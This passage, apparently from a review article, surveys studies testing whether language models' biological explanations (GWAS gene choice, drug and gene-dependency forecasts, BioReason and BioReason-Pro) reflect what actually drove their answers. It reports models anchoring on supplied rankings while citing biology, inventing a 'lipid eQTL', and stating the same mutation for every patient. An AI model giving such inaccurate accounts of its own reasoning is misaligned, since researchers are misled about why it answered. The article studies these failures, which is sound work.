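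Four models gave the same answer to every gene-dependency case, whichever pathways they were given. Their explanations therefore could not be faithful when they credited a particular pathway for the answer.

To check the rationale too, an experiment would have to trace the changed evidence through it. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) describes such a check for multi-step general-knowledge questions. The researchers change one fact that determines the answer and have a model respond to both versions of the source text. The two chains of thought must first differ where the model uses that fact, and each must support its own answer but not the other one. Of 7,276 candidate facts, 71% yielded a pair that met these requirements. The researchers selected pairs for this property, so the 71% doesn't measure how often models are faithful. Biologists could apply the same check to an edited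 drug history.

The strongest models in CellChain include GPT-5.6 Sol, which led the gene-dependency task at 57.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which led the cytokine task at 75.5%. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, have since appeared and may well make better use of the measured responses, but the cytokine task would still contain the giveaway.

### EDB-Bio: revealing one result at a time

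CellChain changes evidence in large blocks, whereas *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reveals real experimental results one by one. Its benchmark, EDB-Bio, covers drug effects on gene activity, gene dependency and links between DNA variants and traits. One hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of the gene LINC00342 in SNU-1 cells. For each hypothesis, the model sees up to 16 results from related experiments and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Half of the hypotheses are true.

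The researchers measure how far each result moves the estimate, in units called decibans:

w = 10 × log₁₀(odds after the result / odds before it)

For example, if the estimate rises from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1 to 4, and w is about 6.

Without any results, the prompt contains only the hypothesis and some background on the drug, gene and cells, which is close to a names-only control. As results were added, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 assigned more probability to the correct answer for drug effects and DNA variants. For gene dependency, the average improvement was too small to distinguish from zero, although both models ranked true dependencies above false ones about 80% of the time. Much of this success may come from recall, because EDB-Bio, unlike CellChain, names the gene and the cell line.

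The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, and every model's average estimate rose after supporting results and fell after contradictory ones. But the changes were too large. They were worst for the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B when it answered without a chain of thought, at about eight times what the outcomes justified. The excess was smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Random variation in a model's stated probabilities makes the excess look somewhat larger than it is.

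The order of the results mattered little for the two strongest models. Igoe and colleagues placed the same convincing result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten. Putting it first made no clear difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimate and moved Claude Opus 5's by only 0.27 decibans, which changes the odds by about 6%. CellChain's test instead reverses the order of the answers.

Experts ranked results from drugs with the same mechanism as more relevant than results from other drugs in the same cell line, but all the models gave the same-mechanism results less weight than that ranking implied. This seems directly relevant to mechanistic explanations. The lower weight may not be a mistake, because the benchmark's mechanism labels can be very broad. For example, it gives the malaria drug artesunate the same mechanism label as belumosudil, which blocks the ROCK enzymes, apparently because its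 data describe both as "inhibitor/antagonist".

The hypothesis in that example was that belumosudil lowers the activity of the gene SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. Igoe and colleagues had trained a version of Qwen3 on the benchmark. Its chain of thought included doubts that artesunate was similar to belumosudil, and dismissed the result for artesunate. It also cited the fact that belumosudil had raised SGMS2 activity in two other cell lines, and the model put the probability of the hypothesis at 20%. The hypothesis was false, since belumosudil also raised SGMS2 activity in the bowel cancer cells.

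This rationale is well grounded and sensible, but it may not be what produced the 20%. The researchers trained another version of the same model to state a probability immediately, and its forecasts were slightly better overall. Its average squared error was 0.193, compared with 0.207 for the version that wrote a chain of thought and 0.25 for always answering 50%. The model evidently did not need to reason in writing to weigh this kind of evidence.

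### When inconclusive results change the answer

In EDB-Bio, inconclusive results changed most models' estimates little on average. This is only partly reassuring, because large rises and falls could cancel out in the average, as corrections and new errors do in CellChain.

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) looked at individual decisions in simulated networks of 20 genes. The genes had invented names, so models couldn't rely on remembered biology. Each network had a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, could block or boost genes and watch three traits of the simulated organism before naming the fault. These models are older than the leading ones in CellChain.

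In one test, the researchers described two possible faults, the result expected from each, and the actual experimental result. They assigned the model one fault as its current hypothesis and asked whether to keep it, switch to the other or call the result uninformative. When the result clearly favoured one fault, six of the seven models were nearly always right. In 43 other cases, the two expected results differed by at most 0.03, and the researchers had told the models that random deviations of up to 0.05 were common. The models still switched hypotheses in 5 to 13 of those cases (12% to 30%).

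The models had to answer in a single word, without reasoning in writing first, which made these mistakes more likely. The mistakes still show a limit of counting changed answers, because a flip rate would count each of these switches as use of the evidence. A rationale that cited the result might even report accurately what changed the model's answer, although the result gave no good reason to change it.

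Gogleva and colleagues also gave the models complete records of earlier investigations, with a median of 22 experiments each, and let them reason briefly before choosing between two faults. When the prompt included what each fault predicted for every experiment, the models were right 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%. The main difficulty was therefore working out what each fault implied, rather than finding the decisive experiment in a long record. A biologist also has to work out what each mechanism implies to judge whether an enrichment table supports one over another.

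The same weakness can go unnoticed when a model's proposed treatment works. Claude Opus 4.6 restored normal traits in all 20 networks of medium difficulty but correctly identified the fault in only 55% of them. In one session, a model identified gene G008 as a possible fault and tested it in three ways. Each result was closer to what the true fault would produce, but the model still named G008 after 14 more experiments. Its treatment worked anyway, because changing another gene can compensate for a fault without correcting it.

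## Choosing genes from ranked lists

In genetics, the evidence given to a model is often a list that software has already ranked. A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many thousands of people to find places where one version of the sequence, called a variant, is associated with a disease or with a trait such as high LDL cholesterol. The stretch of DNA it identifies, called a locus, often contains several genes, and most of the variants do not alter a protein, so researchers still have to work out which nearby gene is responsible. Baichoo and colleagues, whose study appeared in November 2026, tested how a language model chooses the gene and whether the evidence in the prompt helps it.

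### Distance, expression links and colocalisation

The simplest evidence is distance. Geneticists expect the nearest gene to be responsible about two-thirds of the time, according to *The genetic architecture of fibromyalgia across 2.5 million individuals*.

An expression link, or eQTL, connects a variant with a gene's activity. If carriers of a variant have both higher cholesterol and a more active gene X in the liver, the variant may raise cholesterol through gene X. But people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so one variant could affect cholesterol while its neighbour affects gene X. Colocalisation analysis estimates the probability that the same variant affects both.

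These last two kinds of evidence may add less than expected. Schipper, Ulirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying causal gene identification in GWAS loci*, trained a statistical model on 200 loci with 16 measures, including colocalisation. The model did just as well with only four: distance, the number of nearby genes, signs of a protein-changing variant, and a score based on patterns across the whole genome. A language model that gains nothing from expression links may therefore miss very little. Schipper and colleagues also warn that expert-curated answers favour genes close to the variant, which makes distance look more predictive than it is.

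### Four versions of one prompt

Baichoo and colleagues built V2G, a system that gathers evidence on each candidate gene and scores the gene between 0 and 1. For most candidates, the score is either copied from an existing tool's prediction or calculated from distance. GPT-5.2 receives the name of the trait and the candidates in order of score, each listed with its score and flags for an expression link, colocalisation and a protein-changing variant. The model must rank the genes and give each one a probability and a reason of at most 20 words.

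The model must give each gene's name and probability before its reason, and the available usage records show no hidden reasoning. The reasons therefore justify a choice the model has already made, as GPT-4's essays on bare gene lists do.

The main results cover 135 loci where V2G found the reference gene and the existing tool also made a prediction. At another 114 loci, V2G missed the reference gene, and the researchers added it to the bottom of the list. The table shows how often the top choice was correct.

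| What the model received | 135 main loci | 114 loci with an added gene |
|---|---|---|
| No model, only V2G's ordering | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| Full prompt | 0.793 | 0.061 |
| Names and flags, shuffled | 0.862 | 0.456 |
| Names only, shuffled | 0.864 | 0.594 |
| Full prompt with names moved to other rows | 0.284 | 0.439 |

The full prompt tests whether the model improves on the ordering. The model did better than the ordering at 11 of the 135 loci and worse at none. Someone who ran only this test would probably have concluded that the model weighs the evidence well.

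The names-only version tests recall alone by giving the model just the trait and the gene symbols, in shuffled order. The model did better with it than with the full prompt. Some of the benchmark's answers are easy to guess from familiarity. A simple lookup that favours genes that were answers at training loci scored 0.778 on the main loci.

Adding the flags to the gene names tests whether the retrieved evidence helps without the scores. The flags did not change accuracy at the main loci and lowered it at the others, probably because genes that V2G had missed had few or no flags.

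In the last version, the researchers kept the text, order and scores but moved every gene's name to another gene's row, to test whether the model follows the gene or the row. Accuracy was 0.284, but the test almost guarantees a low score. V2G's ordering was right at 71% of the main loci, and the change always moved the top gene off the top row. If each locus has one correct gene, a model that always chose the top row could be right at no more than the remaining 29%. The model's choice of row is more informative. Over all 296 test loci, the model chose the top row 78% to 80% of the time, and the gene whose own evidence had been at the top only 5% to 8% of the time.

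### What the model remembered and what it followed

The results fit a model that used both memory and the supplied evidence, since GPT-5.2's answers changed when names were moved and it did better than guessing when given names alone. It could recall the right gene more often than V2G's ordering found it, but it mostly followed the ordering when given one, which Baichoo and colleagues call anchoring.

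With the full prompt, the model chose V2G's first candidate at 84% to 87% of the loci. With names only, it chose that gene at 47% or 48%, so the two prompts must have led to different answers at more than a third of the loci.

Recall accounts for most of the corrections, and the information behind them does not seem to have been in the prompt. GPT-5.2 ran five times on each of the 296 loci and chose a gene other than the first candidate in 212 of the 1,480 runs. Where V2G had found the reference gene, the model picked a reference gene in 120 of 142 such cases and never replaced a correct first candidate. At every main locus where the model corrected the ordering with the full prompt, it was also right in the matching names-only run. Baichoo and colleagues also trained two simple classifiers on the fields in the prompt. These scored 0.644 and 0.689, lower than the ordering itself.

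Readers can use this to roughly judge a rationale. If the model picks the first gene and cites the gene's biology, the rationale probably omits the score, which may have determined the choice. If the model picks a well-known gene further down the list, the biology it learned in training is more likely to be the real reason.

Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, is an extreme case. It departed from the given order once in 1,480 decisions, at a locus where neither gene was correct, so its accuracy was exactly that of the ordering. The prompt still required a biological reason for every gene, so the model could produce hundreds of plausible justifications for a ranking it had almost certainly copied. Baichoo and colleagues recommend that anyone who applies a language model to a ranked list report how often it departs from the list, along with names-only and moved-evidence controls. Reporting the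 departure rate requires no further runs.

### Is it the position or the score?

A model could favour the first gene because it is listed first or because it has the highest score. In the names-only runs, where the order was random, GPT-5.2 chose the first gene at 23% to 28% of the loci. The lists had a median of four genes, so this is about the rate expected by chance, and position alone seems to have mattered little in those runs.

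A gene's position in the prompt may matter more in longer lists. Neeley, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey and improvement strategies for gene prioritization with large language models*, gave GPT-4 and other early models the symptoms of patients with rare diseases and up to 50 shuffled candidate genes. Genes that came later in the prompt got worse ranks on average, whether or not they caused the disease. Genes with more entries in ClinVar, a database of variants and their medical significance, got better ranks. To counter these biases, Neeley and colleagues repeatedly split the list into random groups of five, had GPT-3.5 score the genes within each group, and averaged each gene's scores. This improved GPT-3.5's accuracy, especially on long lists.

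Outside biology, *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that when a model ranks recommendations, the order of the candidates can also change which of two items it prefers. A model with this bias can look accurate if the list it receives is already well ordered. *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias* (2026) notes that in document search, the first search usually puts relevant passages near the top, so the paper's experiments also use shuffled lists.

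### Limits of the V2G experiment

Baichoo and colleagues note that they did not test every combination of prompt changes (a full factorial design). The two reduced prompts removed the scores, shuffled the genes and dropped the mention of scores from the instructions all at once, so we can't tell how much of the anchoring came from the numbers, the order or the description of the genes as "pre-scored". Contradictory evidence might also make a model defer to the score more than it normally would, but this probably doesn't explain all of the anchoring, because the model kept the first candidate even more often when the prompt contained no contradictions.

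Another weakness is that the main runs date from June 2026 and the altered prompts from October, and the provider may have changed the model in between. A repeat of the full prompt in October scored 0.756, slightly below the June runs. The advantage of names alone is larger against this repeat than against the June runs, so a change in the model can't explain it.

Nobody checked whether the retrieved evidence supported each statement in the rationales, which is the most important limit for judging faithfulness. Baichoo and colleagues still advise reading the rationales as "a record of the evidence a model used", even though their own results give good reason not to.

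### APOB and the "lipid eQTL"

The earlier example of APOB and LDL cholesterol comes from this study. The table shows V2G's data for the four candidates. The score was the only one of these columns included in the prompt.

| Gene | Score | Distance from the variant | Tissues with an expression link | Probability of colocalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDRD15 | 0.94 | 31,000 bases | 2 | 0.997 |
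| APOB | 0.78 | 111,000 bases | 16 | 0.998 |
| LDAH | 0.34 | 332,000 bases | 47 | 0.990 |
| GDF7 | 0.02 | 488,000 bases | 17 | 0.997 |

All four genes had the same flags, so only the score distinguished them. TDRD15, the nearest gene, had the best score, but GPT-5.2 chose APOB, the reference answer.

One reason the model gave for choosing APOB was its protein's role in LDL particles. This probably did drive the choice, because the model went against the score to put APOB first and did so again when given only the gene names. The moved-evidence version can't help confirm this, because APOB's name happened to land on the top row.

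The other reason, the "lipid eQTL", is weaker. Baichoo and colleagues conclude that the model inferred "lipid" from the trait's name. Even without the invented detail, the expression link would be a poor reason to choose APOB, since the other three genes had the same flag. The fuller record would not have supported the choice either, because LDAH had expression links in nearly three times as many tissues as APOB. The colocalisation figures are also doubtful, because V2G calculated them from incomplete data.

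A biologist reading this rationale sees a correct gene, a sound biological argument and what seems to be an independent measurement that agrees with the argument. The model made up that measurement from the question, yet it is the part most likely to persuade someone who already knew about APOB.

The problem is subtler at a second cholesterol locus. In *Paper2Agent*, Miao, Davis and colleagues (2025) connected a language model to AlphaGenome, a program that predicts how a variant affects nearby genes. The model named SORT1 as the most likely gene. It cited the role of SORT1's protein in releasing LDL and a predicted effect on SORT1 in the liver that was extreme compared with other variants (a quantile of 0.99982). That number is real, unlike the "lipid eQTL", but CELSR2 and PSRC1, the two genes emphasised in the original AlphaGenome paper, both scored higher, at 0.99998. The cited number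 therefore gives no reason to prefer SORT1, and the model more likely chose it for its known biology. This is a guess, because Miao and colleagues did not run a names-only version.

### When recall is a good reason

Choosing APOB because of what its protein does is reasonable, and a geneticist would do the same. In the V2G study, the model was most accurate when it had no other information to use.

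In *Large language models identify causal genes in complex trait GWAS*, Shringarpure, Wang and colleagues used names-only prompts as a method for choosing genes. They gave several models a trait and an alphabetical list of the genes near a variant. On recently published loci, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F-score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.66, compared with 0.44 for choosing the nearest gene.

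They also tested the model on 23 unpublished studies from the genetics company 23andMe, to check that it was not just repeating published associations. It scored 0.45 overall on these studies, about the same as the best conventional methods, and did no worse on loci new to the public catalogue of such studies (0.48) than on known ones (0.42). The model must therefore be recalling some general knowledge about genes and traits that it can apply to a new locus, though it may still have read about the same gene in connection with a related trait.

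Relying on recall can also lead to wrong choices. When the trait was newborns' blood levels of the protein complement component 4, Claude always chose C4A, which was wrong. C4A encodes a form of that protein, so "C4A encodes complement component 4" would be a true, convincing and probably faithful explanation of the choice, but the genetic evidence pointed to other genes.

Readers can allow for such failures only if the rationale makes clear that the model relied on recall. For example, *Cross-Phenotype GWAS Supports Shared Genetic Susceptibility to Systemic Sclerosis* scores each candidate gene on nine criteria, including distance, colocalisation and whether GPT-4 chose the gene. Readers can see that the GPT-4 point came from a language model's knowledge of the literature, and can ignore it. If GPT-4 had instead described its choice as based on an expression link, they might have counted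 that link twice.

### A better classifier with unreliable reasons

Researchers can also use a model's choices as input for another program, whose performance then seems to show whether the choices were good. Balan and Feng (2026), in *Mamba-SSM with LLM Reasoning for Feature Selection*, did this with breast cancer. They trained a neural network to tell 1,095 tumour samples from 113 normal ones by the activity of 5,000 genes. They then ranked the genes by saliency, which is how strongly the network's error L responds to a small change in a gene's activity x:

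saliency of a gene = average of |∂L/∂x| over the tumour samples

The researchers gave a small, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 the top 50 genes and their saliency scores. They instructed it to judge every gene against fixed criteria and not to select by rank. It kept 17 genes, and the researchers trained the same kind of network on each set of genes.

| Genes given to the classifier | AUC |
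|---|---|
| 5,000 most variable genes | 0.903 |
| 50 with the highest saliency | 0.832 |
| 17 kept by DeepSeek-R1 | 0.927 |

AUC is another name for AUROC. Balan and Feng conclude that the model's reasoning helped by removing genes that reflect the mix of tissue in a sample more than the cancer itself.

They then compared the 17 genes with a list of 101 established breast cancer genes. This comparison measures only agreement with databases, though they call it an audit of faithfulness. Six of the 17 were on the list, three were known to have no specific role in breast cancer, and eight had no label. The original 50 genes included 16 established ones, and the model rejected 10 of these, including FOXA1, which helps define a major type of breast cancer.

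Six established genes out of 17 is about what chance would give. A random draw of 17 from the 50 would contain 17 × 16 / 50 = 5.4 established genes on average, and six or more about 48% of the time by the hypergeometric formula. By this measure, there is no sign that the model could recognise breast cancer genes.

The higher AUC does not contradict this, because the classifier receives only the activity of the 17 genes, not the model's reasons for choosing them. Its AUC would be the same if the model had chosen those genes for good reasons, for false ones or at random. A high AUC can support the choice of genes, but it doesn't show how the model made that choice.

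Even the evidence for the genes is limited. All 17 were already among the 50, so the filter gave the classifier no new information about the tumours. It may have helped only by making the input smaller. The network averages signals across genes before classifying a sample, so uninformative genes could dilute useful ones. Dropping many genes at random might therefore also have helped, but Balan and Feng report no comparison with random sets of 17 genes. They also used a single split of the data, with only about 23 normal samples in the test set.

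Random gene sets are an important control in studies that predict breast cancer survival. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (2011) compared 47 published gene sets with random sets of the same size. Eleven predicted survival less well than the typical random set, and only 18 did better than 95% of the random sets. *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* attributes this partly to random sets' tendency to pick up cell proliferation. Many genes also differ between tumours and normal tissue, although telling those apart is a different task. *Uncovering biomarker genes with enriched classification potential from Hallmark gene sets* compares each gene set it tests with 50 random sets of equal size. A gene can also predict well for reasons unrelated to disease. *MS-MLB* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing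 multiple sclerosis from blood, lists medication and differences between laboratory batches as possible reasons.

DeepSeek-R1's stated reasons are often wrong even when the gene is a good choice. It kept THY1, an established marker, as a "metabolism-related transcription factor", although THY1 is a protein on the cell surface. It kept MLPH, a marker of one subtype of breast cancer, citing a role in the immune response. It kept PRKAG2-AS1, which has no established role in breast cancer, as a "signaling pathway gene with roles in cancer", a description that would fit hundreds of genes.

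These errors show that the model's reasons are unreliable as biology, but the model could still have acted on them. Balan and Feng could not check this gene by gene because a software fault lost some of the recorded decisions. One result hints at anchoring. FOXA1 ranked 49th of the 50 genes by saliency, and Balan and Feng suggest that the model may reject established genes more readily when they rank low. The moved-evidence test from V2G would check this by giving FOXA1 the top gene's saliency score and position, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking the model again. If the model then kept FOXA1 and justified it by its role in breast cancer, the ranking would have determined the choice and the biological reason would have been added afterwards.

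## Models that receive DNA, protein or cell data alongside text

In the experiments so far, models received the evidence as text. Some newer models also receive biological data, such as a stretch of DNA, as long lists of numbers that no reader can interpret directly. Their explanations often describe details of those data, for example which DNA base a mutation changed, which suggests that the data influenced the answer. Fang and colleagues tested whether this was true in six models. In two of them, BioReason and BioReason-Pro, accuracy barely depended on the biological data, and the explanations often failed to match either the data or the answer.

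### How biological data enter a prompt

BioReason (Fallahpour, Magnuson and colleagues, 2025) predicts which disease a mutation contributes to. It combines Evo2, a model trained on DNA from many species, with Qwen3, a general language model that writes the answer. Evo2 turns each position in a DNA sequence into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the position and its surroundings. Language models also represent each token as a vector, so the developers trained a small layer to convert Evo2's vectors to the length Qwen3 uses. In the version that Fang and colleagues tested, this layer multiplies each vector of 1,920 numbers by a learned matrix to produce one of 2,048 numbers. The converted vectors go into the prompt as if they were words, with 2,048 vectors for the normal sequence and 2,048 for the mutated one.

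The text after the DNA vectors gives the chromosome, a pathway from the KEGG database and short descriptions of the pathway's genes, and ends with a question about which disease a version of a named gene contributes to. In one example, the gene is FUS, the mutation changes an A to a T, and the answer is amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Only the DNA vectors contain the mutation, but FUS is a well-known ALS gene, so a model could answer from the gene's name alone.

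BioReason-Pro does something similar for proteins. It receives vectors that ESM3, a model trained on proteins, computes from the protein's sequence. It also receives text that lists the organism, the protein's known domains (parts with recognisable roles) and a first set of predicted functions. A separate program, GO-GPT, makes those predictions from the same sequence. BioReason-Pro therefore receives information from the sequence both as vectors and as GO-GPT's predictions in text.

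| Model | Biological data | Accompanying text | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioReason | Normal and mutated DNA | Chromosome, pathway, gene names | Name the disease |
| BioReason-Pro | Protein sequence | Predicted functions, domains, organism | List the protein's functions |
| ChatNT | DNA | Only the question | Say whether a signal is present |
| Prot2Text-V2 | Protein sequence | Protein name, organism | Describe the protein's function |
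| Cell2Sentence-Scale | Genes ranked by activity in one cell | Only the question | Name the cell type |
| CellWhisperer | Gene activity in one cell | Sometimes a gene list | Name the cell type |

Unlike the other models in this group, Cell2Sentence-Scale receives its biological data as text, a list of up to 1,000 gene symbols ordered from the most active gene to the least.

### Four tests

The simplest test changes the biological data and keeps everything else the same. For BioReason, Fang and colleagues shuffled the letters of both DNA sequences and recomputed the vectors. Shuffling preserves each sequence's length and mix of letters but destroys the mutation. If accuracy stays the same, it can't have depended on the order of the letters. Running the same prompt twice never changed BioReason's answer, so random variation can't explain the answers that changed after shuffling.

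An evidence conflict is an evidence swap that replaces only part of the input, for example by pairing the DNA of a FUS mutation with the text for a different gene. Both inputs are natural, so the result can't be explained by an unnatural input, as it could be with a shuffled sequence. The researchers used only pairs for which the model had answered the original prompts correctly.

A model might ignore an input because the input contains nothing useful. To check this, Fang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain the information needed, but as Fang and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that the language model could extract it.

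The last test compares the statements in each explanation with the input and with the final answer.

### Which models depended on their data

| Model | Effect of scrambling the data on the score | Input that the answer followed in conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| BioReason | 0.847 to 0.847 | Gene and pathway text (97.9%) |
| BioReason-Pro | 0.855 to 0.856 | Predicted functions (99.7%) |
| ChatNT, splice sites | 0.988 to 0.502 | Not tested |
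| Prot2Text-V2, without name or organism | 0.177 lower | Sequence, over the protein's name (97.0%) |
| Cell2Sentence-Scale 27B | 0.446 to 0.351 | Ranked gene list, over a description of another cell type (93.7%) |
| CellWhisperer, one set of immune cells | 0.98 to 0.53 | Cell data, over another cell's gene list (96.1%) |

The scores measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row. ChatNT's fall to 0.502 shows that its yes-or-no answers depended on the sequence. Those answers may still have been correct for the shuffled sequences, which may no longer contain the splice site in question.

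Shuffling the sequence changed 101 of BioReason's 1,449 answers, a flip rate of 7.0%, but added only one correct answer overall. Of the changed answers, 36 went from wrong to right, 35 from right to wrong and 30 from one wrong disease to another. Shuffling also changed the list of functions that BioReason-Pro gave for 46.8% of 14,102 human proteins, but it improved the list about as often as it worsened it. Both models react to the sequence without gaining accuracy from it.

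Removing the gene's name reduced BioReason's accuracy the most. A lookup table that gives each gene its most common disease in the training data answers 93.2% of the dataset's test questions correctly. Following the text when it conflicted with the DNA therefore made sense, but an explanation that begins with the mutation misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

Fallahpour and colleagues reported 98.3% accuracy for their best BioReason model, compared with 90.0% for a language model that received the DNA as plain letters. They did not release the weights of their best model, so Fang and colleagues instead tested versions from *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (Fesser, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The shuffling result therefore doesn't rule out that Evo2 helped the original BioReason model.

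The conflict result for BioReason-Pro means that GO-GPT had largely determined the answer before the language model started. The protein's sequence still matters, because GO-GPT's predicted functions come from it too. Fallahpour, Seyed-Ahmadi and colleagues report accuracy scores in *BioReason-Pro* that fit this. On a measure that gives more weight to specific functions, GO-GPT alone scored 0.65 and the full system 0.66, so the language model mainly adds the explanation.

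*Lost in Tokenization* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for other models. It tested six models on questions about proteins, giving them the raw sequence, text from standard analysis tools, or both. The protein model Evolla scored 59.9 out of 100 with the sequence alone, 74.0 with the text alone and 70.5 with both. Adding the sequence to the text lowered the scores of four of the six models and slightly raised those of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5. Most of the differences were small. The paper's abstract overstates this result by describing the added sequence as consistently harmful.

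### Did the vectors contain anything useful?

For most BioReason questions, the text alone determines the answer. Fang and colleagues found 165 questions where it does not, because the same text appears with different mutations that lead to different diseases. On these, a probe on Evo2's vectors was right 73.6% of the time, and a probe on the converted vectors that the language model receives was right 73.5% of the time, so the conversion lost almost nothing. A text-only predictor that chose each text's most common answer was right 70.8% of the time.

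That margin amounts to fewer than five questions. Most of the probe's advantage came from 98 questions about one gene, PRNP, on which the probe reached 85.5%. The evidence that BioReason fails to use helpful DNA information is therefore fairly weak outside that gene. Still, BioReason's own accuracy on the 165 questions was only about 42% to 58%, depending on one training setting, which is worse than a lookup based on its text.

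The evidence is somewhat better for BioReason-Pro. The test used 540 proteins chosen from families whose members differ in function, so that the family name alone would not give the answer. The probe on the converted vectors had an AUROC of 0.898 for DNA binding, compared with 0.736 for BioReason-Pro, but for enzyme activity the probe scored 0.713 and the model 0.729. For some functions, but not all, the vectors clearly contained information that the model did not use.

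### Higher accuracy without more use of the sequence

Developers usually give these models supervised training on example explanations, followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning raised BioReason's accuracy from 0.823 to 0.847 and BioReason-Pro's score from 0.829 to 0.855. Both models then scored almost the same when the sequences were shuffled (0.847 and 0.856), so the improvement didn't come from better use of the sequence. Shuffling changed 15.8% of BioReason's answers before reinforcement learning and only 7.0% after it.

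Fang and colleagues repeated the test on 42 versions of BioReason that differed in size and training. The more accurate versions did not consistently depend more on the DNA. Similarly, training sharply raised PertReasonLM's accuracy, but the model hardly depended on the supplied paths.

Fesser and colleagues, who trained those versions, had studied how well such models handle unfamiliar pathways. As supervised training of the smaller model continued, accuracy on familiar pathways rose from about 0.68 to 0.90, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones peaked early at about 0.73 and then declined. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss. But a model can do well on an unfamiliar pathway by remembering a gene in it from training. In the split that Fang and colleagues used from this work, 139 of the 145 held-out questions name a gene from the training questions, and 133 have a DNA pair and a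 disease that appeared together in training.

Fan, Ma and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning on protein questions mainly strengthened superficial keyword patterns (*Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding*).

Some models may rely on their biological data because training gave them no easier way to find the answer. During training, BioReason and BioReason-Pro always had text that pointed to the answer. ChatNT and Cell2Sentence-Scale had no such text, and CellWhisperer always had the cell's data. Prot2Text-V2's training hid the protein's name 80% of the time and, independently, the organism 80% of the time, so both appeared in only 4% of training steps. Fang and colleagues present this pattern as an observation, because the six models also differ in design, task, data and size. Testing the explanation would require training the same model with and without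 the revealing text.

### BioReason: one mutation for every patient

BioReason's explanations follow a fixed plan. The first step gives the changed bases, a position in the genome, the chromosome and the gene, and later steps go from the gene to the disease. Fallahpour and colleagues show a ten-step explanation for a mutation in the PFN1 gene. It starts with a change of C to G, continues through the cell's internal skeleton and the transport of material along nerve fibres, and ends with ALS. They say researchers can use such explanations to examine the model's logic.

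Fang and colleagues checked the first step on the 145 held-out questions. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote in all 145 responses that the mutation changed a T to a C, and it did so again when they shuffled the DNA. Only 111 of the mutations were single-base substitutions; the others added, removed or replaced several bases. Among those 111, the stated change was right 7.2% of the time, compared with about 8% for a random choice among the 12 possible substitutions. The version without reinforcement learning varied its answer and responded somewhat to the DNA, but was right only 3.6% of the time.

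Explanations that state an exact position in the genome have a similar problem. The prompt gives the chromosome and two short stretches of DNA, but not where on the chromosome they lie, so the model must recall or invent the position.

The later steps may be more faithful. If the name FUS led the model to ALS, a passage about what FUS does and how its failure damages nerve cells could describe the real basis of the answer. Only the false first step makes the explanation seem to be about this patient's mutation. The rest is a general account of a gene and its disease, which a reader could get from a textbook.

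The original training did not directly reward a correct first step. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the example explanations, and Fallahpour and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded the right disease, a short final answer and the required format. In the data that Fang and colleagues used, the explanations have a median length of about 2,200 characters, and only 865 of 1,159 name the changed bases. The few characters that name the bases contribute little to the training signal. T to C was also the most common change in the training data, so a model that has not learned to read the mutation would naturally default to it.

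### Training BioReason to report the mutation

Fang and colleagues then trained BioReason to get this step right. They replaced the long explanation with one line giving the changed bases and the type of mutation, followed by the disease, and weighted the tokens from that line onwards more heavily in training. They tried a short DNA window of 257 bases and a long one of 2,048, with three training runs for each.

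| Training text and DNA window | Bases right | Bases right, shuffled DNA | Disease right | Disease right, shuffled DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long explanation, 2,048 bases | 8.0% | 7.5% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| One line, 257 bases | 67.1% | 12.2% | 97.0% | 94.9% |
| One line, 2,048 bases | 53.1% | 9.9% | 98.4% | 95.6% |

The statement about the mutation now depended heavily on the DNA. When the researchers supplied the DNA from a different question, the model with the short window output that question's bases 46.7% of the time. But the disease prediction lost only two or three percentage points when they shuffled the DNA. Most of its improvement over the long-explanation version remained after shuffling, so something other than the sequence must account for that part. Perhaps a short line leaves less room for error than a long explanation.

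The model had also mostly learned to recognise sequences from its training data. On 72 questions whose DNA pair was new, the short-window version stated the right bases 14.8% of the time, while always writing "T to C" would have been right 11.1% of the time.

This experiment shows unusually clearly that an explanation can be grounded in the input without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. After the extra training, the first step was true and grounded in the input much more often, but the answer still hardly depended on the DNA. A biologist who confirmed the stated mutation would have more reason to trust the explanation, even though the mutation had little effect on the prediction.

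### BioReason-Pro: functions missing from the answer

BioReason-Pro learned to explain proteins from about 130,000 examples written by GPT-5. According to *BioReason-Pro*, Arc Institute's announcement of the model, the developers gave GPT-5 each protein's domains, interaction partners, organism and any existing function annotations. GPT-5 never saw the sequence, and it was often told the protein's function. The examples therefore show how to justify known functions from written evidence, but could not show how to draw conclusions from ESM3's vectors.

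Fang and colleagues tested the resulting explanations by giving the model conflicting evidence. Each prompt contained the sequence and predicted functions of one protein, A, but the list of domains from another protein in the same family, B. In 53 of these prompts, B's domains implied a function that A does not have, such as binding DNA. All 53 explanations cited the domain entry that implied this function, and 23 also stated the function in the model's own words, but none of the final answers included it.

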